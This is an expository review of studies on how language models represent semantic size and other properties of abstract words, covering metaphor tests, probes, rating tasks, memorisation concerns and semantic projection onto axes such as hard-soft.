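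Each question gave the start of a sentence, such as "To roar is like a(n)...", and asked which of three objects made the most fitting metaphor. In half of the 512 questions, one object was big, one medium and one small. In the other half, which served as a control, all three were nearly the same size. The researchers also matched the three words for length, so "spaceship" and "dust" could not appear in the same question. Each model answered the whole set ten times.

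People picked the big object 49 per cent of the time for big abstract words and 34 per cent for small ones, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. They picked the small object 25 per cent of the time for big words and 41 per cent for small ones. People therefore do link conceptual size with physical size, but only weakly, and many of their choices went against the link. Some of the 74 participants may also have found the English words difficult, since they were also given prompts in their native languages.

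GPT-4o matched objects to the semantic size of words more closely than people did, choosing the big object 50 per cent of the time for big words and 26 per cent for small ones. Vicuna-7B, a small text-only model, chose the big object 33 per cent of the time for big words and 35 per cent for small ones, so its choices showed no sign of depending on semantic size.

Yao and colleagues compared the strength of such preferences using a measure they call certainty, which is the share of the most popular choice minus one third. A serious flaw of this measure is that a model can score well by favouring the same kind of object whatever the word. Qwen-VL-Chat picked the big object 48 per cent of the time for big words and 45 per cent for small ones. It barely distinguished the two kinds of word, yet its certainty for big words was 14 points, close to the 15 for people.

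The difference between the two percentages is a better measure because it cancels out a general preference for big objects. The difference is 14.6 percentage points for people, 24.1 for GPT-4o and 2.3 for Qwen-VL-Chat.

### Whether training on images helped

Yao and colleagues concluded that multimodal training is crucial for a human-like understanding of size. Their best evidence comes from open models for which they could test both a text-only version and a multimodal model built on it. Recalculated as gaps, their results are:

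| Text-only model | Gap (points) | Multimodal model built on it | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 5.1 | Yi-VL-6B | 16.2 |
| Yi-34B | 13.4 | Yi-VL-34B | 18.7 |
| Qwen-7B | −1.6 | Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.0 | LLaVA (Mistral) | 14.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | −1.3 | LLaVA (Vicuna-7B) | 8.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.1 | LLaVA (Vicuna-13B) | 9.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.9 | CogVLM2 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.9 | MiniCPM | 26.4 |

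The multimodal model has the larger gap in every row. Several of the differences between the models are small enough to be chance, since there were only 128 questions with objects of different sizes for each kind of abstract word, but their consistent direction suggests a real difference.

Images may not have been the cause, because training a model on images usually also means training it on more text, such as captions and answers to questions, which may make it better at multiple-choice tests in general. The details of the training also evidently matter a great deal, since CogVLM2 and MiniCPM were both built from Llama-3-8B and trained on images, yet their gaps differ by 21 points.

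Images aren't necessary for the effect either. The text-only GPT-3.5 had a gap of 25.0 points, slightly larger than GPT-4o's and well above that of people. Yao and colleagues also ran the 110 questions from the 2022 study, on which people had a gap of 19 points. On these questions, Qwen-7B had a gap of 1.8 points and its text-only successor, Qwen1.5-7B, had a gap of 26.5, so a better text-only model was enough to produce the effect.

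### Telling the models to consider size

The researchers repeated the test with an added instruction, "Consider the semantic size of the given abstract word." GPT-4o's gap rose from 24 points to 54, so it could match words to objects by size much more consistently than it did when choosing its own basis for a metaphor. People's gap may also have been modest because a fitting metaphor can depend on many things besides size, but the study reports no results for people given this instruction.

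The instruction didn't help every model. Yi-34B's rate of choosing the big object rose from 49 to 67 per cent for big words and from 36 to 61 per cent for small words, so the gap between them fell by half. Mentioning size seems to have made it favour large objects whatever the word. Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B still had gaps of about 1 point or less.

### Looking for size in the activations

Yao and colleagues trained probes on 14 of the open models, seven text-only and seven multimodal, to find out whether the models contained information about size that their answers didn't reveal. They gave each model a word and recorded the output of its attention heads, the parallel units that carry out the attention step in each layer, at the last token. The probe for each head was a logistic regression that used this output to estimate the probability that the word was big.

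The researchers used 128 abstract and 256 concrete words, half of them big and half small, and kept 30 per cent for testing.

The probes classified between 48.5 and 64.1 per cent of abstract words correctly by size, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For concrete words, the range was 51.4 to 75.2 per cent. Accuracy was higher for concrete words than for abstract words in every model.

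The study also reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen big word higher than a randomly chosen small one. Guessing again gives 50 per cent. The probes scored between 66 and 74 per cent on abstract words and between 76 and 85 per cent on concrete ones, so the activations do contain some information about the size of abstract words.

Accuracy and area under the curve lead to different conclusions about whether images help. The multimodal model was more accurate than its text-only counterpart in six of the seven pairs, the result Yao and colleagues emphasise. But it had the larger area under the curve in only three of the seven pairs for abstract words and four of the seven for concrete words. The accuracy results are also fragile because the test set had only about 38 abstract words, so one word is worth 2.6 points, and four of the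 six wins were by less than a point.

How well Mistral did depends on the measure. Its accuracy on abstract words was 48.5 per cent, which Yao and colleagues took as a sign that it had trouble grasping size. Yet its area under the curve was 70.4 per cent, higher than most other models', and its gap in the metaphor test was nearly the same as people's. A probe can rank words fairly well and still classify them badly if it puts the dividing line between big and small in the wrong place, which may be what happened here.

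The probes learned only to separate very big words from very small ones, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether the activations place medium-sized concepts in between. It would also have left open whether a model uses one scale for both objects and ideas. Training a probe on objects and testing it on ideas would test this more directly, but the study reports no such result.

### The web-shopping test

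The last experiment tested whether models prefer products with "bigger" titles. Yao and colleagues took 200 products from Amazon listings and had GPT-4o write three new versions of each title: one with ordinary polishing, one meant to be eye-catching and one meant to have a larger semantic size. A model then saw four copies of the product that differed only in their titles and chose one. A model choosing at random would pick each title 25 per cent of the time.

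When given only text, GPT-4o chose the semantically big title 47.8 per cent of the time, the eye-catching one 27.6 per cent, the polished one 16.7 per cent and the original 7.9 per cent. GPT-3.5 chose the big title less often, 33.7 per cent of the time. When models were given only a picture of the page, most choices were close to random. With both text and picture, GPT-4o's share of choices for the big title fell to 30.5 per cent, compared with 29.6 per cent for the eye-catching one.

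Yao and colleagues interpret the preference as a response to semantic size and say it is stronger in multimodal models, which they describe as more emotionally engaged. The numbers give little support to either claim. The words in the original titles had an average Glasgow size rating of 3.83 and those in the semantically big titles 4.05, a difference of 0.22 on a seven-point scale. The eye-catching titles averaged 3.99, only 0.06 below the big ones, yet GPT-4o chose them far less often. Something else about the wording must have mattered, such as how much the title praised the product or how much detail it gave. GPT-4o also wrote the titles, so it may have preferred the most elaborate ones it had produced.

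The text-only condition allows the same eight comparisons between multimodal models and their text-only counterparts as the metaphor test. The multimodal model chose the big title more often in three of them and less often in five. Yi-VL-34B chose it 50.4 per cent of the time against 31.6 for Yi-34B, but CogVLM2 chose it 21.9 per cent of the time against 36.3 for Llama-3-8B. The experiment shows that the wording of a title can sway a model's choice between identical products, which matters for anyone who lets a model shop for them, but it is weak evidence about size and no evidence about emotion.

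### Frequency, association, arousal and importance

The metaphor test is better evidence about size than the shopping test, but its big and small words also differ in other ways. Word frequency is the easiest of these to rule out as an explanation. Both abstract words in a pair came with the same sets of objects, so a general preference for common objects would affect both words equally and leave no gap. Frequency could still matter if the preference for common objects were stronger with common abstract words. The researchers tried to prevent this by matching frequencies, but they let the logarithms differ by up to 2, which allows one word to be about seven times as common as its match if the logarithms are natural, and a hundred times if they are base ten. Even so, frequency could produce the gap only if big words were consistently more common or consistently rarer than small ones, and the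 size ratings are almost unrelated to familiarity.

Ordinary association between words is harder to rule out as an explanation. Yao and colleagues used another language model to turn words into vectors and left out any object whose similarity to either abstract word was above 0.6, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. This removes the closest associates, but big abstract words could still be somewhat closer, on average, to big objects, because the two may appear in the same kinds of text. Their claim that association cannot explain the results is therefore too strong.

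Arousal is a more serious alternative explanation, because the researchers did not control for it at all. Big abstract words are more arousing than small ones, and so are big objects. A model that matched arousing words with arousing objects would therefore appear to match them by size. The problem may be worse in this study than in the norms as a whole because, like the 2013 experiment, it used only abstract words that were clearly big or clearly small.

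Objects whose size and arousal point in opposite directions could separate the two explanations. A warehouse is large and dull, while a wasp is small and alarming. If a model finds that a crisis is more like a warehouse, it is probably following size, and if it prefers the wasp, arousal. With many such questions, a researcher could estimate both influences at once:

P(object *o* for word *w*) ∝ exp(*a · Sw · So* + *d · Aw · Ao* + *c*)

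*Sw* and *So* are the sizes of the word and the object, and *Aw* and *Ao* are their arousal, all measured as differences from the average. The constant *c*, different for each object, accounts for that object's general appeal. If *a* stays above zero with arousal in the formula, size has an influence that arousal can't explain. Every word in the metaphor test has size and arousal ratings in the Glasgow norms, and Yao and colleagues have published their questions, so anyone could run this analysis on a current model.

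Importance is a different problem because it may be part of what people mean when they call an idea big. In English, a big decision is an important one, and the instruction to rate "magnitude, or extent" does not exclude that sense. People also connect size with power, although Schubert, Waldzus and Giessner, in *Control Over the Association of Power and Size*, found that information and practice can overcome the connection. Liu and Lupyan, in *Cross-domain semantic alignment*, found that people match doctors with pianos and nurses with violins. Since doctors are not physically larger than nurses, status is a likely basis for matching them with the larger instrument.

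The Glasgow norms contain no ratings of importance, so researchers would have to collect them before adding importance to the formula. They could then include large but unimportant objects, such as a car park, and small but important ones, such as a vaccine. A model that compared truth to the vaccine would be following importance more than physical size. People might do the same, and the model's answer would then be human-like without placing truth on a scale of physical size.

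## Asking models for ratings and for free descriptions

Researchers can also ask a model about an abstract concept without comparing it to an object. They can name a dimension and ask for a number, as the Glasgow and Lancaster studies did with people, or they can ask what comes to mind without naming a dimension. A rating shows whether a model can place justice on a given scale, and a free description shows whether it brings up that kind of property unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models both ways, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the models did far better at the ratings.

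### Free descriptions

For the free descriptions, Chlapanis and colleagues repeated two earlier studies of people with language models. In the first, from 2018, people listed properties, situations and associations for German abstract nouns. The models were given 293 of these nouns in English and asked for four properties of each, and they went through the list ten times. The prompt included the example "sympathy", with the properties hug, friends, joy and sun. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then sorted every property into one of four categories. A hug is something the senses can detect, friends are a social relation, and joy is an inner state. Sun is a verbal association, meaning a word that merely goes with the noun. This last category also includes other abstract words.

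Each noun then had four percentages for people and four for each model. For each category, the researchers correlated each model's percentages with people's across the 293 nouns, then averaged the four results. They estimated that percentages from two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.375. GPT-5.4 reached 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 0.26. Larger models did no better than small ones. Qwen3 8B came second, while GPT-OSS 120B came second to last.

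The models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned fewer inner states and emotions. They mentioned sensory properties about as often as people did, but for different nouns. The models' answers were also much more similar to one another than to people's answers, even though the models came from different companies.

In the second study, from 2024, people wrote five clues to help a partner guess a word. For 236 abstract words, the best model scored 0.361, compared with 0.91 between groups of people. For 119 concrete words, the models scored between 0.29 and 0.53, with the human ceiling again above 0.9. Even the best model fell far short of people on concrete words, though the gap was wider for abstract ones, so Chlapanis and colleagues go too far in concluding that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

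Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured it. In the first experiment, people responded to German words and the models to English translations, so any difference in meaning could lower the models' scores. The second experiment used English words and found a similar gap, so translation can't explain most of it. Sorting the properties into categories may also have introduced error. The human ceiling comes from comparing answers coded in a single study, whereas the comparison with models also includes disagreement between different coders. In the first experiment, Gemini chose the same category as a human coder for 67 per cent of properties. Recoding three models' answers by hand changed their scores by only about 0.01 on average, but two human coders in the 2018 study had agreed on only 77 per cent of properties. Having Gemini recode the people's answers too would give a fairer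 ceiling, but it would probably still leave a large gap, since random disagreements tend to average out over many properties.

### Ratings on named dimensions

For the ratings, Chlapanis and colleagues used 751 nouns that people had rated in 2017 on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion, morality and quantity. The models rated their agreement with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion" from 1 to 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings had the highest average correlation with the human ratings, at 0.760, followed by Claude Opus 4.6's at 0.755.

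The researchers give two estimates of the ceiling set by human agreement, about 0.89 in the main text and about 0.78 in an appendix. The lower estimate is more credible because the appendix explains how they calculated it, from ceilings for single dimensions that range from 0.62 to 0.91. If it is right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agrees with people almost as well as one group of people agrees with another.

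Model size made the most difference on the five sensory dimensions (colour, taste or smell, touch, visual form and sound):

| Model | Sensory | Self-motion | Emotion and thought | Social | Space, quantity and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
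| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can rate sensory content only once they are large enough. But Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are the same size, and their sensory scores differ by almost one point, so training must also matter a great deal. The negative scores are also odd, because a model with no information about the senses should score near zero. Llama 3.1 8B, at −0.16, may have misinterpreted the question.

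The researchers' main conclusion is that models have the relevant knowledge but, when describing a concept freely, do not use it as people do. The contrast between the two tasks supports this, though the tasks also used different words. The 751 nouns in the rating task include concrete ones, so a model could do well on the sensory scales just by telling concrete nouns from abstract ones. This shortcut would help little with free description, where the main scores come from abstract words alone. Scoring the ratings on only the abstract nouns would make the comparison fairer.

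Asking whether justice is harder than quartz is more like asking for a rating than for a free description, because the question names the dimension. Consistent answers would show that a model can place justice on a scale of hardness when told to, but not that hardness affects how it otherwise describes justice.

### What the activations contain during free description

Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for the missing properties inside two of the models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. Many features respond to a recognisable topic.

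To find candidate features, the researchers took 426 nouns with strongly sensory, emotional, social or abstract meanings. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write ten sentences ending in each noun, removed the noun, and recorded which features were active when Gemma was about to supply it. They kept features that responded to at least five nouns from one category. They then asked Gemma for properties of the 751 rated nouns and correlated each feature's activation with the human ratings.

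For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation with the ratings of between 0.6 and 0.8. Features for space, quantity and time did worse. Some features matched people's ratings better than Gemma's direct numerical ratings did. Picking the best of many features exaggerates the match, but only slightly. With 751 words, the best of 10,000 unrelated features would reach a correlation of only about 0.15 by chance.

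It is less clear what the features represent. One that correlated with the sensory ratings at 0.575 responds mainly to food. Foods have strong tastes and smells, so such a feature will follow sensory ratings fairly well, but it can't place thunder or velvet on a sensory scale. A social feature responds mainly to family relations. Both examples come from the layers shown on a public website. The researchers found stronger features in other layers, but they say most of the strong ones have no obvious meaning.

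The features affect what the model writes. When the researchers held one feature at a high value, the share of social properties in Gemma 3 4B's descriptions rose by 14.7 points. The equivalent rise was 9.4 points for inner states and 5.3 for sensory properties. The researchers treat this only as a check that they had labelled the features correctly, because forcing a feature upwards does not show how the model normally uses it.

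### Why an earlier study found weaker agreement on the senses

The high sensory scores in the table above seem to contradict two other findings. Xu and colleagues found weak agreement on the senses, and *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) reports better agreement on the Glasgow norms than on the Lancaster ratings of the senses.

The age of the models probably explains much of the difference. Xu and colleagues tested four older models, checking whether each agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. They detected no shortfall for GPT-4 on the seven Glasgow dimensions, four of the six senses and two of the five parts of the body. The other three models fell short on every sense and every part of the body. GPT-4's correlation with average human ratings of touch was already 0.76.

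The questions also differed. The Lancaster questions are about experience, while the 2017 ratings measure how strongly people relate a word to something such as colour. The OpenAI models at first replied to the Lancaster questions that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing. Chlapanis and colleagues kept the original first-person wording. Nobody can tell how much each difference matters until someone tests the newer models on the Lancaster questions. The two studies largely agree on movement, where Xu and colleagues found the weakest match with people. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12 on self-motion, and larger models did no better than small ones.

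Xu and colleagues also linked the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to training on images, because the improvement was greatest on the dimensions most related to vision. The newer results suggest that images are less important. Qwen3 8B, a text-only model, scored 0.81 on the sensory dimensions, while Qwen3-VL 8B, which was also trained on images, scored 0.30.

### Agreement on order and on position

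A correlation can be high even when a model uses the scale quite differently from people. In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) examined this by asking two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models to rate 695 English words that children learn early. The models rated the words on 21 properties, ten times each. Every model's ratings correlated with people's at above 0.82 for concreteness, imageability and how easily a body can interact with something, but below 0.45 for arousal.

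Even where the models put the words in about the right order, they often squeezed or stretched the scale. They also gave nearly all function words the same low concreteness, whereas people rated "in" and "more" as more concrete than "of" and "because". Showing the models between 10 and 50 per cent of the human ratings did not clearly improve the results. It is therefore safer to use a model's ratings to rank words than to fix their positions on the scale. Given the low scores for arousal, these models' arousal ratings would be a poor substitute for human ones when trying to separate semantic size from arousal.

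Models can match people's average positions on a scale quite closely when the question names both ends. In the party game Wavelength, one player gives a clue to a hidden number between two opposites, and another player guesses the number. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) describes an experiment with 50 pairs of opposites, some physical (hot and cold) and some abstract (deep thought and shallow thought), with two hidden numbers for each pair. For the clue "early winter", people's guesses averaged 76 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100). The study had 708 participants and collected 40 guesses for each of the 100 problems.

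In each model family, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the best model's guesses correlated above 0.9 with the average human guess. Smaller models did worse, and Qwen3 8B had particular trouble near zero. The problems were fairly easy, however, because the researchers had chosen the less subjective pairs of opposites and, for each hidden number, the clue that worked best with people. People's guesses were more spread out than the models', so a model can get the average position right and still be much too certain of it.

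### Colours as reference points

Colours can also serve as physical references, since they have measured coordinates. *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 720 people who had rated how strongly they associated 71 colours with 70 concepts, including justice, love and greed. The people saw patches of colour, while GPT-4 received the six-character colour codes used in web pages and rated each pairing from 0 to 1.

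For each concept, the researchers correlated GPT-4's 71 ratings with the human averages. The mean correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human group. GPT-4's correlations for individual concepts ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. Asking GPT-4 to think first of the colours it associated most and least with the concept made no difference. Averaging ten answers at a higher temperature raised the mean correlation to 0.69.

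GPT-4 did better on concrete concepts than on abstract ones because people associate concrete concepts with fewer colours. Once the researchers controlled for how concentrated the human associations were, concreteness no longer predicted GPT-4's success. Similarly, a model might do badly at placing an abstract concept on a hardness scale because people themselves have no definite idea of where it belongs. A study of hardness would need enough human answers to check this.

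The journal version, *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026), adds a test in which people interpreted the colours in charts. Palettes based on GPT-4's ratings were easy to interpret, and some worked better than palettes based on human ratings.

The colour study resembles the mineral procedure because it compares each concept with many points in a measured space. But it measures association, which can be strongest at any point in that space, so it does not place justice above or below a particular colour.

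### Recalled norms or a graded scale

The Glasgow and Lancaster norms have been online for years, so a model may have seen them during training. If it rates "justice" low on concreteness by repeating the published number, the rating is not evidence of how it represents justice. This concern is realistic because, according to *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), 21 models could recall the items of well-known psychological questionnaires and how to score them.

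However, models seem unlikely to be recalling all the norms from memory, because they match some columns of the same published table much better than others. In *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (Trott, 2024), GPT-4 rated 379 ambiguous words from the Glasgow norms with their meanings specified. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.81 for concreteness, 0.69 for semantic size and only 0.39 for dominance.

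The correlations between scales also differed between GPT-4's ratings and people's. Semantic size and dominance correlated at 0.09 in people's ratings of these words and at 0.38 in GPT-4's, so GPT-4's ratings seem to link size with power more than people's do. Arousal and valence correlated at 0.31 for people and −0.16 for GPT-4. If GPT-4 had been copying the table of human ratings, it would have reproduced these correlations.

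Partial memorization is harder to rule out. Concreteness and valence ratings appear in several popular collections, so a model may have memorized them better than dominance ratings. Xu and colleagues repeated some of their tests with other published norms and got similar results in most cases, but Gemini's correlation for arousal fell from 0.66 to 0.15. Gemini may have memorized the Glasgow ratings, or the different instructions may have caused the drop. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because the other norms were also public.

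For a stronger test, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, recommend collecting new human ratings, which no existing model can have seen, or using words that no published norms cover. With a fully open model, researchers can also search the training data for the norms. The Wavelength researchers took the first approach and collected the human guesses themselves, so the high correlations there cannot come from remembered ratings, although the models may have read about the game.

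Conde and colleagues also suggest replacing human ratings with a model's in a statistical analysis to see whether the conclusions change. When Trott did this with ratings of how much a word sounds like its meaning, none of the eight predictors changed direction, though three changed in strength. This is a good test of whether the ratings are useful but a poor way to detect memorisation, since perfectly memorised ratings would also pass.

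Success on new words would show that a model can extend a scale beyond any ratings it has memorised, but not how graded the scale is. A model that divided words into only two groups, concrete and abstract, and rated every word in a group the same could correlate well with people across a mixed list while being unable to order justice, freedom and kindness. Researchers should therefore also calculate the correlation among words that people rate close together, using enough raters to make the human order reliable.

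Both sets of norms leave out hardness, so researchers who want a human standard for a large set of abstract nouns would have to collect new ratings. Conde and colleagues report that a participant can give about 1,000 ratings an hour and that 10 to 15 participants per word are usually enough. At that rate, 15 people could each rate the hardness of 300 abstract nouns in less than 20 minutes.

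## Reading a concept's position from the model's vectors

Comparisons, ratings and free descriptions all depend on a model's answers, which refusals and stock phrases can distort. Researchers can avoid these problems by reading a concept's position directly from the model's vectors, because the model then only has to process the word, not answer a question about it.

### Projecting a word onto an axis

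The usual method is semantic projection. It finds a direction by subtracting the vectors of two opposite words, the poles of the scale. For hardness, this gives the axis *d* = hard − soft. The position of any other word is then:

position = (concept − soft) · *d* / |*d*|²

Here |*d*| is the length of *d*. The formula projects the word perpendicularly onto the line through the two poles and gives its position on that line, where "soft" is at 0 and "hard" is at 1.

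In an invented example with two-number vectors, soft is (1, 0) and hard is (4, 4), so *d* is (3, 4) and |*d*|² is 9 + 16 = 25. If justice is (3, 3), subtracting soft leaves (2, 3), and the position is (2 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.72. If kindness is (2, 0.5), subtracting soft leaves (1, 0.5), and the position is (1 × 3 + 0.5 × 4) / 25 = 0.20. Justice is therefore most of the way from soft to hard, and kindness is close to soft.

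The same formula gives the position of a physical reference. If granite is (5, 2), its position is (4 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 25 = 0.80, which makes it slightly harder than justice. Positions can also fall outside the range between the poles, as diamond would at (7, 5), with a position of 1.52. A researcher could project all ten Mohs minerals this way and see which two justice falls between.

Some studies don't subtract the soft pole, and some divide by |*d*| instead of its square. These choices change the zero point and the size of the unit, but not the order of the words or their correlation with human ratings. A position of 0.72 therefore has meaning only relative to the positions of other words.

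### Why a shared axis is not yet a shared scale

The formula gives a number for any word, including "Tuesday", so getting numbers for both justice and granite doesn't show that the two are comparable. Two words can also get similar numbers for different reasons. Suppose the first number in each invented vector tracks firmness to the touch and the second tracks severity. Severity then contributes 12 of justice's 18 points before the division by 25, but only 8 of granite's 20.

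Abstract words might also be further along the hardness axis just because they are abstract. This would happen if the direction for concreteness were not at right angles to that axis. For example, if being abstract added 1 to a word's second number, it would raise the word's position by 4/25, or 0.16. Without that increase, justice would be at 0.56, much further below granite. The increase would not change the order of justice and kindness, or the order of the minerals. A model could therefore rank minerals correctly, and rank virtues as people do, without having a common scale for both.

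### How well projection agrees with people

Researchers had already used differences between word vectors to find directions such as gender. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, turned this into a general method and tested it on many properties. They mainly used GloVe, which is much simpler than a language model and gives each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers. GloVe learned these vectors from how often words occur near one another in about 42 billion tokens of web text.

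The tests covered nine categories: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, cities, American states and first names. The researchers paired these with 17 properties, such as size, weight, danger and wealth, wherever the combination made sense. This gave 52 tests, such as animals by size. In each test, 25 people placed the items on a slider from 0 to 100.

The median correlation between projections and average human ratings was 0.47. Correlations ranged from −0.15, for cities by cost, to 0.94, for first names by gender. In the median test, projection put 65 per cent of pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Disagreement among the raters explains little of the shortfall, since the average ratings from two halves of the group typically correlated at 0.94.

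The axes contain some information about the middle of the scale as well as about extreme items such as whales and mice. In the 32 tests with statistically significant results, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47.

These results only indirectly support placing justice and granite on the same hardness scale. Each test compared things within one category, so none shows that the positions of a whale and a city on the size axis are comparable. Grand and colleagues did not test hardness, and they left abstract nouns to future work.

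Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used the activations of two Llama 3 models to project 360 words onto 32 axes, including soft–hard. They compared the results with a survey of 1,750 Americans that updated a semantic differential study from 1958. Correlations ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8 across the axes, and the 3-billion-parameter model matched the survey slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter one. The axes are correlated, so agreement on one may partly reflect agreement on another. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, had earlier found correlated axes in the vectors that models look up before their first layer. The survey also includes human ratings of hardness, which the Glasgow and Lancaster norms lack.

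### Choosing the pole words

Because "hard" and "soft" have several senses, an axis between them may measure several things at once. Suppose the researcher in the invented example replaces "hard" with "harsh", whose vector is (2, 5). The axis becomes (1, 5), which moves justice to 0.65 and granite to 0.54. Justice now ranks above granite, although neither word's vector has changed.

Averaging several words at each pole reduces the influence of any one word. For size, Grand and colleagues used "large", "big" and "huge" at one end and "small", "little" and "tiny" at the other, then averaged all nine differences between their vectors. This is the same as subtracting the average small word from the average large word. An axis from a single pair of words is unreliable. Across all the properties, a single difference was typically at an angle of 57 degrees to the average of the other eight, where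 0 would mean the same direction and 90 no relation.

The subtraction is also essential. When the researchers projected onto the words at only one end of the scale, the median correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.06. This is probably because a vector for "big" contains much that is unrelated to size, and subtracting the vector for "small" removes what the two words share.

An axis can order items poorly even when each of its poles is an average over several words. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, found that an axis from "slow" words to "fast" words put only 46 per cent of pairs of sports in the right order. They then adjusted such axes to fit human ratings of some items, while keeping each axis close to the original. Average accuracy on held-out items rose from 64 to 80 per cent with GloVe and from 64 to 71 per cent with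 BERT, an early language model.

Human ratings were not enough without pole words. Erk and Apidianaki had so few rated words, and so many numbers in each vector, that they could fit an axis perfectly even after shuffling the ratings at random. Only held-out words can therefore test an axis.

The adjusted axes also predicted the order of words better than their exact positions. Because the study standardised its ratings, guessing the average for every word would give a mean squared error of about 1. The adjusted axes had an error of 0.7 with GloVe but about 2 with BERT, so the BERT positions were less accurate than guessing the average, even though their order was better than chance.

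Researchers can check pole words without any ratings. In *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) left out each word in turn and checked whether it fell nearer to its own end of an axis built from the rest. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026) proposes a reliability score based on simulated documents. For hardness, researchers can check pole words more directly by comparing several sets on materials whose order of hardness is known. They can keep the best set and only then project justice onto its axis. This prevents them from choosing the poles that give the expected answer for justice.

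### Choosing the layer and the sentence

Using a language model instead of GloVe also requires choosing a layer and a sentence to put the word in. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) measured how close the two words in synonym and antonym pairs are at each layer. In Pythia, the two kinds of pair differed modestly in closeness at the input, but the difference disappeared in later layers. GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 showed a similar pattern. Trained probes could still tell the two relations apart, so the vectors still contained the distinction. It would therefore be a mistake to place justice by checking whether its vector is closer to "hard" or "soft", since both may be almost equally close.

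No layer is best for every model. Kozlowski and Boutyline used layer 8 in the smaller Llama model (about 30 per cent of the way through) and layer 40 in the larger one (about 50 per cent), because preliminary tests showed clear structure there. Erk and Apidianaki averaged the top four layers of BERT and noted that other layers might have worked better. A researcher can use materials to choose the layer, as with the pole words, before looking at any abstract concept.

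Erk and Apidianaki also averaged each word's vectors over many sentences. This weakens the influence of any one sentence but mixes the word's senses. Some sentences containing "justice", for example, would use it as a judge's title. Kozlowski and Boutyline instead put every word into the same four prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaged the results. The four prompts performed similarly. Using identical prompts also prevents differences between legal and geological texts from affecting the positions of "justice" and "granite".

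### Concepts as regions

Averaging over sentences also assumes that a concept belongs at a single point, whereas the theory of conceptual spaces treats a concept as a region. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) describes spaces made of quality dimensions such as weight, pitch and brightness. Each object is a point in such a space, and objects seem more alike the closer their points are. The theory usually adds that the region for a natural property is convex, meaning that anything between two things with the property also has it.

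On this view, justice might cover a range of hardness, from a lenient sentence to a severe one. A researcher could estimate the range by projecting the vectors for "justice" in many sentences onto the hardness scale and measuring their spread. If kindness formed separate clusters for its gentle and resilient senses, a single convex region would misleadingly include the gap between them. The researcher could treat the clusters as two concepts or drop the requirement that concepts be convex. In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández Conde argues that none of the main cognitive reasons for convexity makes it compulsory.

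Gärdenfors also distinguishes dimensions as people experience them, which would include the softness of a pillow, from dimensions in scientific theories, which would include scratch hardness. He argues that experiments on perception, not physics, should determine the structure of experienced dimensions. If so, a series of reference materials for kindness should be spaced by how hard people find each one rather than by Mohs number. The theory also allows dimensions not based directly on the senses, such as those for social roles, but Gärdenfors concedes that little is known about their geometry.

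### Building a space from prototypes

Conceptual spaces are difficult to build because most require people to judge many pairs of items. In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) built them from language models instead, without pole words. They point out that if "banana" is the only example of a sweet food, the resulting axis may measure yellowness. They represent sweetness by a prototype, the vector of the description "a very sweet food". To score a banana, they give the model the phrase "food item banana" and take the dot product of the activation at the end of the prompt and the prototype's vector. Including the category helps distinguish, for example, the fruit orange from the colour.

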